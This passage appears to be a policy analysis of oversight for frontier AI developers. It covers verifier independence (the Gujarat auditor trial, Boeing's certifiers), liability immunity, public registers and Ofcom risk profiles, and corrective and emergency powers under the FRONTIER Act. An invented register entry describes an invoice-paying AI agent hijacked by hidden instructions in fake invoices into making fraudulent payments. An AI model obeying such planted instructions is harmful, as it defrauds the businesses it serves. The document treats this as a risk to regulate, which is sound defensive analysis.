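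A ban on fees that depend on results stops only the most direct pressure on a verifier, because a client can still base its decision to rehire the verifier on those results. Suppose a verifier has two clients, each paying $5 million a year. If it reports that one client's safeguards are inadequate, it still collects this year's fee in full, but that client may hire someone else next year, and the verifier would lose half its income.

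When a test has two reasonable readings, even an honest assessor will find it easier to choose the one that keeps a client. For an accounting firm with thousands of clients, reputation is often worth more than any single client. An assessor with two clients has less reason to protect its reputation, because it has only one other client to lose.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues, 2013). Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. The scheme already had some protections, including a limit on how many years in a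 row an auditor could work for the same plant.

These protections did not work. Auditors reported that about 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. An unusual number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, as would be expected if they had chosen the results in advance.

The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

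1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant had no choice.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
3. Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

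Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied with the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules. So the difference came from the incentives, not better auditors.

The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the plants under the old rules. This is a modest fall, since a standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ from one another. Most of it came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator once it knew how much they really polluted.

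This may be the most relevant experiment available, but it has limits as a guide to AI. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much random assignment or repeat measurements would have achieved without the other. Repeat checks would also work well on an AI verifier's test results but less well on its conclusions, because no one can measure the adequacy of a developer's safeguards the way a second engineer can remeasure pollution with the same equipment. Finally, the trial addressed auditors' honesty rather than their ability. Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure smoke, but an honest AI verifier may still fail to find a dangerous ability.

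### Boeing's in-house certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets approved companies certify much of their own work, with company employees signing off parts of a design on the agency's behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees, and they reported to it directly. Under the system that Boeing joined in 2009, Boeing selected them and they reported to Boeing managers.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. A House committee's report on how the aircraft won approval, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and had described the result as catastrophic.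 Some Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency.

The committee also obtained Boeing's 2016 internal survey of these employees. Of the respondents, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA was badly placed to notice, because an office of about 45 people oversaw some 1,500 at Boeing.

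The argument for delegation is still serious. American airlines had an excellent safety record under the same system in the decade before the crashes. After the crashes, the head of the FAA told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Congress kept delegation in its 2020 reform, but required the FAA to approve the individuals a company selects and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them.

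A licensed AI verifier would be in a better position than Boeing's certifiers because it would have its own managers and might also have other clients. Its report would also reach the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. But the Boeing case shows a danger that the Gujarat case does not. The people with delegated authority had the technical knowledge, but it didn't reach the agency because the agency had too few experts to ask the right questions. If the Commerce Department handed all its testing to verifiers, it would soon be unable to tell which of them were competent.

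### Changing who picks and pays

Gujarat's two main reforms should be adopted together. If developers paid into a common fund but still chose their verifiers, a verifier would still need to please them to get work. If an official chose the verifier but the developer negotiated the fee, the developer could underpay a strict one. An official should therefore choose the verifier and pay it from a fund to which all developers contribute.

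Pooling fees requires no additional experts, so the shortage of experts is no reason to delay it. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026, which the California committee quotes, suggests government or pooled funding so that evaluators can stay independent of any one developer. American financial regulation already works partly this way, since listed companies pay a compulsory fee to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors. The main risk is that the agency in charge of the money sets the fees too low or favours certain evaluators when assigning work, so it should publish the fees and its reasons for choosing each evaluator.

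Choosing a verifier is harder when few are licensed. Suppose seven developers qualify as very large and three verifiers have licences. A lottery would give each verifier two or three clients, but it might send a team of biologists to a company whose main danger is cyberattacks, or send people to assess a company where they used to work. An official could instead draw at random from the verifiers that are qualified and free of conflicts. If only one verifier meets both conditions, no draw is needed, and the developer still does not make the choice.

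The shortage affects rotation more than any other remedy. A new team may need months to learn how a frontier developer trains and tests its models, and rotation would remove the team that already knew. Gujarat had a form of rotation before the trial, and false reports were still common. EU law generally requires listed companies to change their financial auditors after ten years, but that is far too long for AI. A term of about three years seems a reasonable compromise if the verifier cannot lose it by displeasing its client, and that security would do more for independence than frequent rotation.

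An inspector of auditors addresses a different problem, which is poor work that nobody notices. The US accounting board examines the working papers for selected parts of finished audits and questions the staff who did the work. In 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the board found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board picks riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. It is still alarming for a profession with agreed standards and a century of practice, both of which AI verifiers lack.

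The FRONTIER Act would allow a more thorough check: repeating part of the work. The Under Secretary's power to order extra assessments seems to include asking a different licensed verifier to reproduce the first one's findings. Ordering these checks at random would be similar to Gujarat's repeat measurements. If a verifier runs 40 tests on a new model, a second team could repeat four of them, picked at random after the first has submitted its results. If the first verifier had exaggerated or botched ten of the 40, the second team would have a 70% chance of repeating at least one of those. This takes a tenth of the testing work, so even a small profession could manage it.

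The shortage of verifiers will probably shape the law more than any of these choices. Under the bill, very large developers would have to retain a verifier a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client. If that verifier is still the only one a year later, they would all have to use the same firm. The firm would not have to please anyone, but the Under Secretary could hardly revoke its licence. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, would report every year on the number of verifiers, their independence and whether they can meet demand. It would be wiser to start the duty to retain a verifier only when at least three have licences, with a fixed final date so that slow licensing cannot postpone it forever.

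### Immunity from lawsuits

The FRONTIER Act tries to attract verifiers by protecting them from lawsuits. If a frontier model caused a catastrophe, nobody could sue a verifier that had assessed it, provided the verifier had a licence at the time. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct.

The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. A victim would have to show that the verifier acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit. This would require clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. A verifier that had followed the bill and the Under Secretary's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

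A careless verifier would therefore face little risk from victims' lawsuits. Suppose its staff skipped half the planned tests to meet a deadline, and the model later helped criminals black out several cities. The families of people who died could sue the developer, but a suit against the verifier would almost certainly fail, because skipping tests to save time is negligent, perhaps reckless, but hardly an attempt to achieve a wrongful purpose. Businesses that lost only money could not sue the verifier even if it had lied. The bill's verification provisions forbid verifiers from making knowing misstatements, but they provide fines only for developers, so a verifier's main penalty would be losing its licence.

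There is a strong case for giving verifiers some protection from liability. Suppose a verifier earns $5 million a year from a developer, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a court will hold it responsible for $10 billion of damage. Its expected loss is $10 million a year, twice the fee. No insurer would cover that risk cheaply, and only firms with nothing to lose would apply. Fear of lawsuits can also make verifiers vaguer, because clear statements can be quoted against them in court.

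These arguments support a limit on damages better than they support almost complete immunity. Germany, for example, caps a financial auditor's liability for ordinary negligence in auditing a listed company at €16 million, but sets no cap for gross negligence or intent. An AI verifier could face a similar cap of perhaps three times its yearly fee, an amount that an insurer could cover. The insurer would then have a reason to check whether the verifier follows its plan, and would charge more if it did not, which would add another outside check on the verifier.

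Immunity for verifiers would be easier to defend if they were assigned at random, paid from pooled fees and subject to repeat checks, since these safeguards would catch careless work before it hurt anyone. The bill as introduced grants the immunity but leaves most of the safeguards to the Under Secretary. A developer could choose its verifier, pay it and decide whether to hire it again, while anyone harmed by a bad assessment would have almost no recourse against the verifier.

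## Public registers and risk profiles

Officials can't assign a verifier to a developer, or re-examine a product that a company has exempted from the rules, unless they know that the company and the product exist. Governments keep this information in registers, but they use the word for three different things. A company list shows who is regulated. A system register lists each product with its risk class or assessed risk. A risk catalogue contains a regulator's evidence about which features tend to cause which harms, not information about particular companies. Companies use that evidence to assess their own products.

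### Lists of developers

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a list of companies. A large frontier developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without first filing a disclosure statement with the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The statement would give the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts, including one responsible for receiving inquiries. A privately held company would name everyone who has owned at least 5% of it in the past five years. A publicly traded company would name only an owner of 50% or more, and often there is no such owner.

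The developer would renew the statement every year, or sooner if a frontier model changed hands or the details changed materially. It would also pay a fee to cover the cost of the scheme. The Under Secretary would publish a list of the companies that had filed. A company that failed to file, or filed false information, would face a penalty of $10,000 a day. Over a full year, that is $3.65 million, about 1% of what the smallest company on the list spends on AI. The penalty is a weak deterrent, but the form is short and few companies would risk bad publicity to avoid filing it.

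Officials could use the statement to find out whom to call if a model escaped, or who had bought it if the developer sold it, but the statement would contain nothing about how dangerous the model is. Anyone could also use the list of developers to calculate a compliance rate, by checking how many had published a framework and an audit summary. Nobody could calculate such a rate for New York City's hiring law. However, the list would omit frontier developers below the financial thresholds.

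New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also require large developers to file ownership and business information with state agencies and keep it current, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The federal bill's sponsors added this requirement to their earlier draft before introducing the bill in July.

With each new or substantially modified model, a developer would publish a machine-readable report on its own website, covering the model's intended use, its restrictions and the results of any catastrophic risk assessment. A university or newspaper could gather these reports into a register of systems, but the bill doesn't require any official to do so.

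### The EU database

According to the European Commission's *Article 71*, the AI Act requires the Commission to collect such information in a mostly public database of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Developers must also register systems that they have judged not to be high-risk. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists what each kind of entry must contain under the Act as amended by the Digital Omnibus in July 2026. The entries for the two recruitment tools described earlier would differ as follows.

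| Information in the entry | Tool that ranks applicants (high-risk) | Tool that formats CVs (exempted by its developer) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's name and contact details | Yes | Yes |
| Product's name, intended purpose and status | Yes | Yes |
| Short description of its data and how it works | Yes | No |
| Condition that the developer relies on for the exemption | Not applicable | Yes |
| Reasons why the condition applies | Not applicable | Deleted in 2026 |
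| EU countries where it is on sale | Yes | Deleted in 2026 |
| Declaration of conformity and instructions for use | Yes | No |

Neither entry has a field for how risky the developer judged its system to be. Public authorities that use high-risk systems must also register and include a summary of their study of the system's effects on fundamental rights, which is the nearest thing to a published risk assessment.

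In November 2025 the Commission proposed to stop registering exempted systems. Industry largely welcomed the proposal, while civil society groups and some legislators warned of an enforcement loophole, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. The European Parliament and the member states kept the registration requirement after the EU's data protection bodies objected, Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports. The European Union's official text does shorten the register entry, by deleting points 7 and 9 from one section of Annex VIII. Under the original wording, in Statewatch's *Annex II*, developers had to give "a short summary of the grounds" for treating the system as not high-risk and list the member states where they offer it.

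The legislature says a shorter entry is more proportionate. But it saves developers very little work, because they must still write the full assessment before selling the system, and it omits the summary, which was the most useful part of the entry. The formatting tool's entry will give its purpose and cite the condition about narrow procedural tasks. A developer that wrongly exempted a ranking tool could file an almost identical entry. National authorities can ask for the full assessment, but the summaries would have helped them decide which developers to ask. A job applicant in Portugal will also be unable to tell from the entry whether an exempted tool is on sale there.

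Systems used by police and border authorities go into a closed section of the register that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Under Article 49 of the Act, the closed entry for an exempted system does not include the condition the developer relies on for the exemption. Developers register systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity networks, with national authorities instead.

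It is unclear when companies must start registering their systems. The Digital Omnibus postponed the classification rules and most duties for Annex III systems to December 2027, but it did not change the separate article on registration. Henning (2026), in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, pointed out that companies might therefore have had to register by 2 August 2026, about a year before the database will exist. The more sensible reading is that nobody has to register yet, because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk or exempt do not apply either.

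The database will also be missing many systems at first. The Act will not apply to most high-risk systems already on the market in December 2027 unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though developers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An employer could use a ranking tool launched in 2026 for years without it ever appearing in the database.

### How a service uses Ofcom's risk catalogue

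Britain has the most developed risk catalogue. Its Online Safety Act 2023 covers search engines and services on which users can post content or contact one another. Ofcom, the regulator, publishes a Register of Risks, which sets out its research on the causes and effects of illegal online harms. Ofcom condenses this research into Risk Profiles, tables that link features of a service to particular harms. Every company the Act covers must take the relevant profile into account.

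Suppose a small company runs an app on which people buy and sell used musical instruments. Users post photos and prices, send each other private messages and can sign up under any name. Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026) recommends a process with four steps:

1. The company looks for its own features in the Risk Profile. Goods for sale, private messages and anonymous accounts are all risk factors. For this app, they point towards fraud and the sale of stolen goods, and towards grooming if children use it.
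2. It assesses 18 kinds of illegal content separately, from terrorism to animal cruelty, and any others it has reason to expect. It rates each as negligible, low, medium or high, according to how likely the harm is and how badly it would affect people. It has had 60 complaints this year about instruments that never arrived, so it rates fraud as medium. It finds no sign of animal cruelty and rates that as negligible.
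3. It chooses safety measures, puts them in place and records how it reached each rating. The ratings have practical consequences, because Ofcom's codes of practice recommend some measures only for services with a medium or high risk of a particular harm.
4. It reviews the assessment at least once a year and makes a new one before any significant change. If it wanted to add an AI assistant that haggles with buyers, it would have to assess the assistant first. Ofcom (2025) promised to monitor whether companies do this before they introduce AI features.

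Ofcom can demand the record at any time. It can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, if the assessment is not "suitable and sufficient".

Under fixed categories, a legislature might declare every marketplace with private messages high-risk, and the instrument app would then carry the same duties as one where people sell knives. Under the British system, the company must use evidence to assess how much a risk factor matters for its own app. If it had blocked payments outside the app and received no complaints for two years, it could reasonably rate its fraud risk as low.

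The company behind the instrument app also has less freedom than a developer under California's SB 53. It may use its own method, but it must still reach and justify a separate rating for each of the 18 kinds. According to Wiggin's *What can we learn*, Ofcom expects companies to explain low and negligible ratings thoroughly and support them with evidence. A company with several risk factors therefore effectively has to disprove a presumption of higher risk. For grooming and images of child sexual abuse, Ofcom provides more detailed rating tables, which brings the system closer to fixed categories where the harm is worst.

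A catalogue of known harms will miss a feature that nobody has abused yet. A busy company may also treat the catalogue as complete and not consider other risks. The Act tries to prevent this by requiring companies to consider how people use the service, including in ways the company did not intend.

### What Ofcom found in the first assessments

In 2025 Ofcom collected 104 records, 72 on illegal content and 32 on risks to children, according to Linklaters' *The first (proper) year of the UK’s Online Safety Act #1*. They ran to more than 10,000 pages. Ofcom's *The Online Safety Act results* shows that three companies neither sent their records by the first deadline nor asked for more time.

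Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) reported "notable issues" with companies' risk assessment records. Ofcom told them to assess every kind of harm, analyse their features better, base their decisions on relevant evidence and show why they trusted their safeguards. In 69 of the 104 records, the company had not named anyone responsible for the assessment, according to Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety*.

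The ratings themselves are more worrying. techUK's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector* notes that no service rated itself high-risk for exposing children to suicide or self-harm content. One major platform rated itself low-risk for every harm it analysed. Molly Rose Foundation's *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025), a briefing by a suicide prevention charity, cited that platform and asked why Ofcom was failing to act. Companies had a reason to choose low ratings, since higher ones can require more safety measures. A service with good safeguards may deserve a low rating, but it is hard to believe that none of the services was high-risk for self-harm content.

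Ofcom told 11 platforms that it had serious concerns, and all of them sent revised assessments or more information, according to Ofcom's *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (2026). Resolver's *What Ofcom’s Year 1 Reviews Reveal About Year 2 OSA Risk Assessments* adds that Ofcom had asked five companies to reconsider their ratings.

The most instructive case is Snap, which owns the messaging app Snapchat. Ofcom's *Snap Inc’s compliance assurances* (2026) reports that Snap's risk assessment had apparently left some kinds of illegal content unrated and may have rated others too low. Ofcom had compared the assessment with other evidence about the service, as its *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* explains. Snap's first revision did not satisfy Ofcom, which offered the company a last chance to avoid a formal investigation. Snap then reassessed all its ratings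 by 1 December 2025. Ofcom saw "significant and meaningful change" and closed the case in January, but it did not rule that the new assessment complied with the Act.

Ofcom persuaded Snap to change Snapchat's ratings rather than setting them itself. It could do this because it knew enough to doubt the original ratings and was able to investigate. The new ratings obliged Snap to put a broad range of safety measures in place. The file-sharing service Pixeldrain also reassessed its risk after Ofcom intervened, and began checking uploads against known images of child abuse, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom updates enforcement programme on CSAM risks in file-sharing services*. The message board 4chan was less cooperative, and Ofcom fined it for several breaches, with a separate penalty for failing to carry out a suitable risk assessment, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom releases public 4chan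 decision under UK online safety rules*.

Ofcom has since asked 30 companies for a second round of assessments, covering 43 services, by 31 July 2026. It also asked for the name of the person responsible for each.

### What an entry for an AI agent could look like

A regulator could write similar profiles for AI agents. It might list hijacking through hidden instructions as a risk for agents that read messages from strangers, and fraud as a risk for agents that can spend money. A developer would look up its agent's features, test for the harms listed for them and file an entry in a system register. The example entry below describes an invented product, and all its figures are invented too.

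| Field | Entry | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Agent that handles invoices for small businesses | Everyone |
| Capabilities | Reads e-mail and invoices, fills in web forms, makes payments | Everyone |
| Permissions | Can pay up to €500 per invoice without approval | Everyone |
| Number of users | 40,000 businesses | Everyone |
| Risk factors in the regulator's profile | Reads messages from strangers; spends money; acts without approval | Everyone |
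| Safeguards | Compares payees with past invoices; owner can freeze all payments | Everyone in outline; regulator in detail |
| Evidence | Agent wrongly paid 6 of 3,000 fake invoices containing hidden instructions | Totals for everyone; the fake invoices for the regulator only |
| Developer's rating | Payment fraud: medium; leaks of business data: low | Everyone |
| Expiry date | 31 January 2028, a year after filing | Everyone |
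| Events that reopen the entry | Higher payment limit; access to a new kind of account; new underlying model; more than 100,000 users; fraud losses above €50,000 in a month | Everyone |

The agent failed in 0.2% of the tests. If each of the 40,000 businesses receives one such invoice a month, the agent will make about 80 wrong payments a month, worth at most €40,000 in total. If the developer raised the payment limit to €5,000, the maximum monthly loss would rise to €400,000, although the model and its test results had not changed. A register that recorded only the model's capabilities or its training compute would not show this increase.

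The last event on the list, monthly losses above €50,000, works like an exception in a bank's back-testing because it should be rare if the developer's estimate is right.

The FRONTIER Act has a comparable trigger, called a "substantial modification". This is a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights, that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would have to publish a new report before or at the time of the change. The Under Secretary would write the criteria for which changes count.

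### Secrecy, stale entries and checking

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information private. A criminal who could read the six fake invoices that fooled the agent would know what to send. But companies have little reason to hide the agent's permissions, since every customer can see them in the settings.

The FRONTIER Act would let a developer black out parts of a published report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The developer would have to describe and justify each redaction, keep the original for five years and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. This item-by-item approach is better than the EU's closed section, which hides every entry in certain areas of policing and border control, however harmless the details are. But the bill does not require anyone to approve the redactions in advance, so a developer could black out too much and wait for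 an official to object.

Publication can also make assessments less candid. If a company publishes a high-risk rating for its own product, journalists can report it and injured customers can cite it in court. In Britain, only services in certain categories will have to publish summaries of their illegal content assessments. Ofcom expected these summaries by October 2026, but in June it had not yet published the register of those services. Publishing the risk factors and test totals next to the rating would help. A low rating would look odd beside poor results, so the company would gain less from it.

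A register also has to be kept up to date. The AI Act tells developers to do this but gives entries no expiry date, so a bankrupt start-up's product could stay listed as on the market indefinitely. With a yearly expiry date, an abandoned entry would lapse without an official having to notice it. But a year is too long for an agent that changes every week. Reopening events can catch changes sooner, but only if the developer admits that one has occurred. The list of events should therefore be short and limited to things an outsider can observe, such as a new payment limit.

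The biggest weakness of any register is that officials may never read what companies file. Ofcom has estimated that the Online Safety Act covers more than 100,000 services, so it has 104 records, or about one for every thousand services. Ofcom could still choose the services that mattered most because it already knew a good deal about them. National authorities in the EU will know much less about thousands of small developers that have exempted their own products.

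Authorities could estimate how many registered exemptions are wrong with fairly little work by checking a random sample. If an authority requested the full assessments for 100 exempted systems from the database and found that 15 of the exemptions were wrong, it could be fairly confident that between 9% and 23% of all registered exemptions are wrong. It could then decide whether to inspect more of them or tighten the conditions.

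A sample of the database would not reveal developers that never registered. To find them, the authority could ask a few hundred employers which hiring tools they use and check whether each tool is in the database.

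## What follows when an assessment finds a problem

An inspector may find that a hiring tool was wrongly exempted, or a verifier may find that a safeguard is weak. Whether the developer then acts depends largely on the legal consequences of the finding.

The mildest consequence is that the finding is published. Customers, journalists and investors may then put pressure on the company, which works best if they can understand the finding and customers can switch to a competitor. A law can also require the company to reply in writing. A regulator can go further and order the company to correct the fault, fine the company, remove a legal protection it earned by passing an assessment, or block the product.

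Ayres and Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* that a regulator needs a full range of measures, and should start with persuasion and move to harsher ones only if the company doesn't cooperate. An agency that can only punish a company by closing it will hardly ever do so, and companies know this. Ofcom handled Snap in roughly the way the book recommends, and got new ratings without a fine.

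The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, has mild consequences and one very severe one, with little in between.

### A month under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose the bill has become law, and on 1 March 2029 the verifier of a very large developer reports that the company's danger threshold for biological weapons is too high. It recommends stronger filters on the current model and a lower threshold for the next one. The U.S. House of Representatives bill sets these deadlines:

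| Latest date | Step | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March (day 0) | Verifier's report | Under Secretary and developer |
| 15 March (day 14) | Developer's description of its corrections | Verifier |
| 22 March (seven days later) | Verifier's signed opinion on those corrections | Developer |
| 31 March (day 30) | Developer's post-assessment report, including the opinion | Under Secretary |
| 31 March (day 30) | Summary of the findings and redacted copy of the verifier's report | Public |

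Suppose the developer promises the filters by 1 June and says it will study the threshold. The verifier must say whether these steps are adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation, and would probably approve the filters and reject the study. The developer then summarises the findings for the Under Secretary. It would gain little by making them look better than they are, because the Under Secretary has had the original report since day 0 and a material misrepresentation or omission can lead to a fine.

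The public learns less, because the bill does not require the developer to publish its reply or the verifier's opinion of it. A reader would find out that the threshold was too high but not that the company had declined to lower it. The bill also exempts assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials from freedom-of-information requests. If the developer blacks out too much of the public copy, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions within 30 days. Publishing the verifier's opinion as well would be an easy improvement, because most readers would next want to know whether the company had fixed the problem.

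A faster procedure applies to new information. The verifier has seven days to file a supplemental report once it concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, that its recommended corrections would no longer be enough, or that something in the developer's post-assessment report is no longer accurate. If 1 June passes without the filters and the verifier concludes on 10 June that the promise no longer holds, the deadlines are:

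- 17 June for the supplemental report;
- 24 June for the developer's reply to the verifier;
- 1 July for the verifier's opinion;
- 8 July for the developer's response to the Under Secretary.

The developer does not have to publish supplemental reports, so the public might not learn about the broken promise until the next regular report. The verifier must file that report by 1 September, and the developer must publish it within another 30 days.

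If a verifier finds that a model's safeguards fall short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter directly to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary cross-posted from the Canary Institute's website, estimates that this duty would cover roughly five companies, because only the largest developers need a verifier. For the rest, the government would rely mainly on the developers' own incident reports. The commentary also notes that the Secretary is not required to act on a referral.

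It also criticizes the bill for giving officials no power to investigate an incident, such as a right to demand documents. This criticism is fair for smaller developers. For the largest ones, however, the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment and see the unredacted report and the evidence behind it, so officials could learn a good deal through the verifier.

### Whether the developer must fix anything

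As worded, the bill requires a developer to state the corrective actions it "has taken or intends to take", but does not require it to make the corrections the verifier recommends. The fines in this part of the bill cover conduct such as failing to retain a verifier, refusing it access, missing a reporting deadline and misleading the Under Secretary. They do not expressly cover failing to make a recommended correction.

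Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that sends its reply a week late therefore risks a $7 million fine, even if it has installed every recommended safeguard. A developer apparently risks no fine for changing nothing, as long as it replies honestly and on time.

A government lawyer could still point out that the bill extends "corrective action obligations" to risks from a company's internal use of its models, which suggests that the drafters thought such obligations existed. But the bill never states any such obligation for the developer, and a court would probably hesitate to impose daily fines based on a passing phrase. The developer's stated intention is also hard to enforce. If the company never meant to install the filters, it misled the Under Secretary, but if it changed its mind in May, its statement was true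 at the time.

Later regulations could help, because the bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". But this requirement appears among the rules for verifiers, and only verifiers hold licences, so it may cover only corrections to the verifier's own work, as a developer would argue in court.

The rules on frameworks look like a safer route. The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for them, and a large developer that doesn't comply with its own framework can be fined up to $1 million a day. A regulation could require every very large developer to promise in its framework that it will either make the verifier's corrections by a fixed date or agree on an alternative with the verifier. Ignoring a correction would then breach the framework. A developer could still argue that Congress never meant the framework rules to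 be used this way.

Even without such a rule, companies would have reasons to make most corrections. The Under Secretary can order a fresh assessment to check whether they did. If someone later sued a developer over a disaster, a report naming the missing safeguard would be very damaging evidence, and the bill gives immunity to verifiers but not to developers. These pressures would probably be enough to get a company to add a cheap filter, but they are less likely to persuade it to delay a launch for four months while a rival goes ahead.

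An official should review a verifier's recommendation before it becomes compulsory, because verifiers will be new to the work and sometimes wrong, and binding recommendations would otherwise let an unelected private firm dictate the design of a product. These concerns also form a respectable argument for leaving the final decision to the developer, but they are a poor reason to make the recommendation optional.

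The EU has a procedure of this kind. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request mitigation measures if its evaluation of a model raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, and it can fine a developer that refuses. If the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding. With a similar power, the Under Secretary could make the developer's promise to install filters by 1 June enforceable. The developer could still propose a different fix, but it could no longer quietly drop its promise.

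### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power covers every frontier developer, however small. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need their agreement.

An order can be limited to one group of users, one purpose or one way of accessing the model, or it can apply only while a particular safeguard is missing. In the example, the Secretary could stop the model from answering detailed questions about viruses until the filters worked, and leave the rest of the service running. By default, the order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so the developer could not get around it by distilling the model into a new one.

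The process starts with a provisional order, for which the Secretary needs only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 April 2029:

1. The developer has until 11 April to request a hearing. The Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it, but can also choose the hearing officer.
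2. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the request, so by 11 May at the latest.
3. The provisional order ends on 16 May, after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner.
4. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one ends, with a written finding that gives the facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.

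If the Secretary misses the deadline, the restriction ends. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts, or a final order when no provisional one is in force. A slow department could therefore lose the power to restrict a model that is still dangerous.

Every order must state what would end it and describe any correction that would remove the imminent risk. The Secretary must lift the order once those conditions are met or the danger has passed, and must respond within 14 days when a developer applies to have it lifted. This lets the government compel a correction, because the developer cannot resume the restricted activity without it. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and people who do so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

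No court can review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. The developer can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must move quickly. The order stays in force during the suit unless the court suspends it. The court can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Under that standard, judges usually leave close technical questions to the agency.

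A developer earning $20 million a day from a suspended model would lose $900 million in 45 days. If the Secretary then let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, no court could ordinarily review the provisional order. That is too much power for an official who might dislike a particular company. Aviation law handles this better. When the FAA revokes an operator's certificate with immediate effect, the operator has two days to ask the National Transportation Safety Board whether there is an emergency, and the board must answer within five days. A similar check would protect AI developers without keeping a dangerous model in use during the dispute.

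It is also unclear how close the danger must be. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and the section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan repeats this without narrowing it. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next decade arguably presents that risk today. On this reading, the Secretary could suspend many models, and verifiers would have to refer most serious failures within 72 hours.

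The ordinary meaning of "imminent" suggests that the disaster must be near. A court would probably give the word some weight, because otherwise the drafters had little reason to define the term separately. But this narrower reading leaves the Secretary powerless against a developer that refuses to fix inadequate safeguards when no disaster is near. Congress could solve this problem by giving officials an ordinary power to require corrections and keeping the emergency power for emergencies.

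The emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised orders. *Congress moves at tech pace* raises the concern that it would also leave the Commerce Department, which has little experience of such work, in sole charge of the model while other agencies dealt with an attack.

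The restriction applies to federal officials and does not mention state courts. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Florida is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The bill would preserve states' generally applicable laws, so such an attempt might survive if it rested on one of them, though OpenAI would presumably argue that the state's real aim was to impose new duties on a developer.

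For now, developers decide on most pauses. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to slow down, and OpenAI also suspended training of its strongest models, according to Lau and colleagues. A voluntary pause can start sooner than any federal order, but the company also decides when it ends.

### Legal protection as a reward for passing

A law can also reward developers for passing an assessment and withdraw the reward if they later fail. Early versions of California's SB 813 proposed this through a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. According to the bill summaries that CalMatters reproduces, the presumption would have applied in lawsuits against a developer for personal injury or property damage if a designated private organisation had certified the model or application at the time of the injury.

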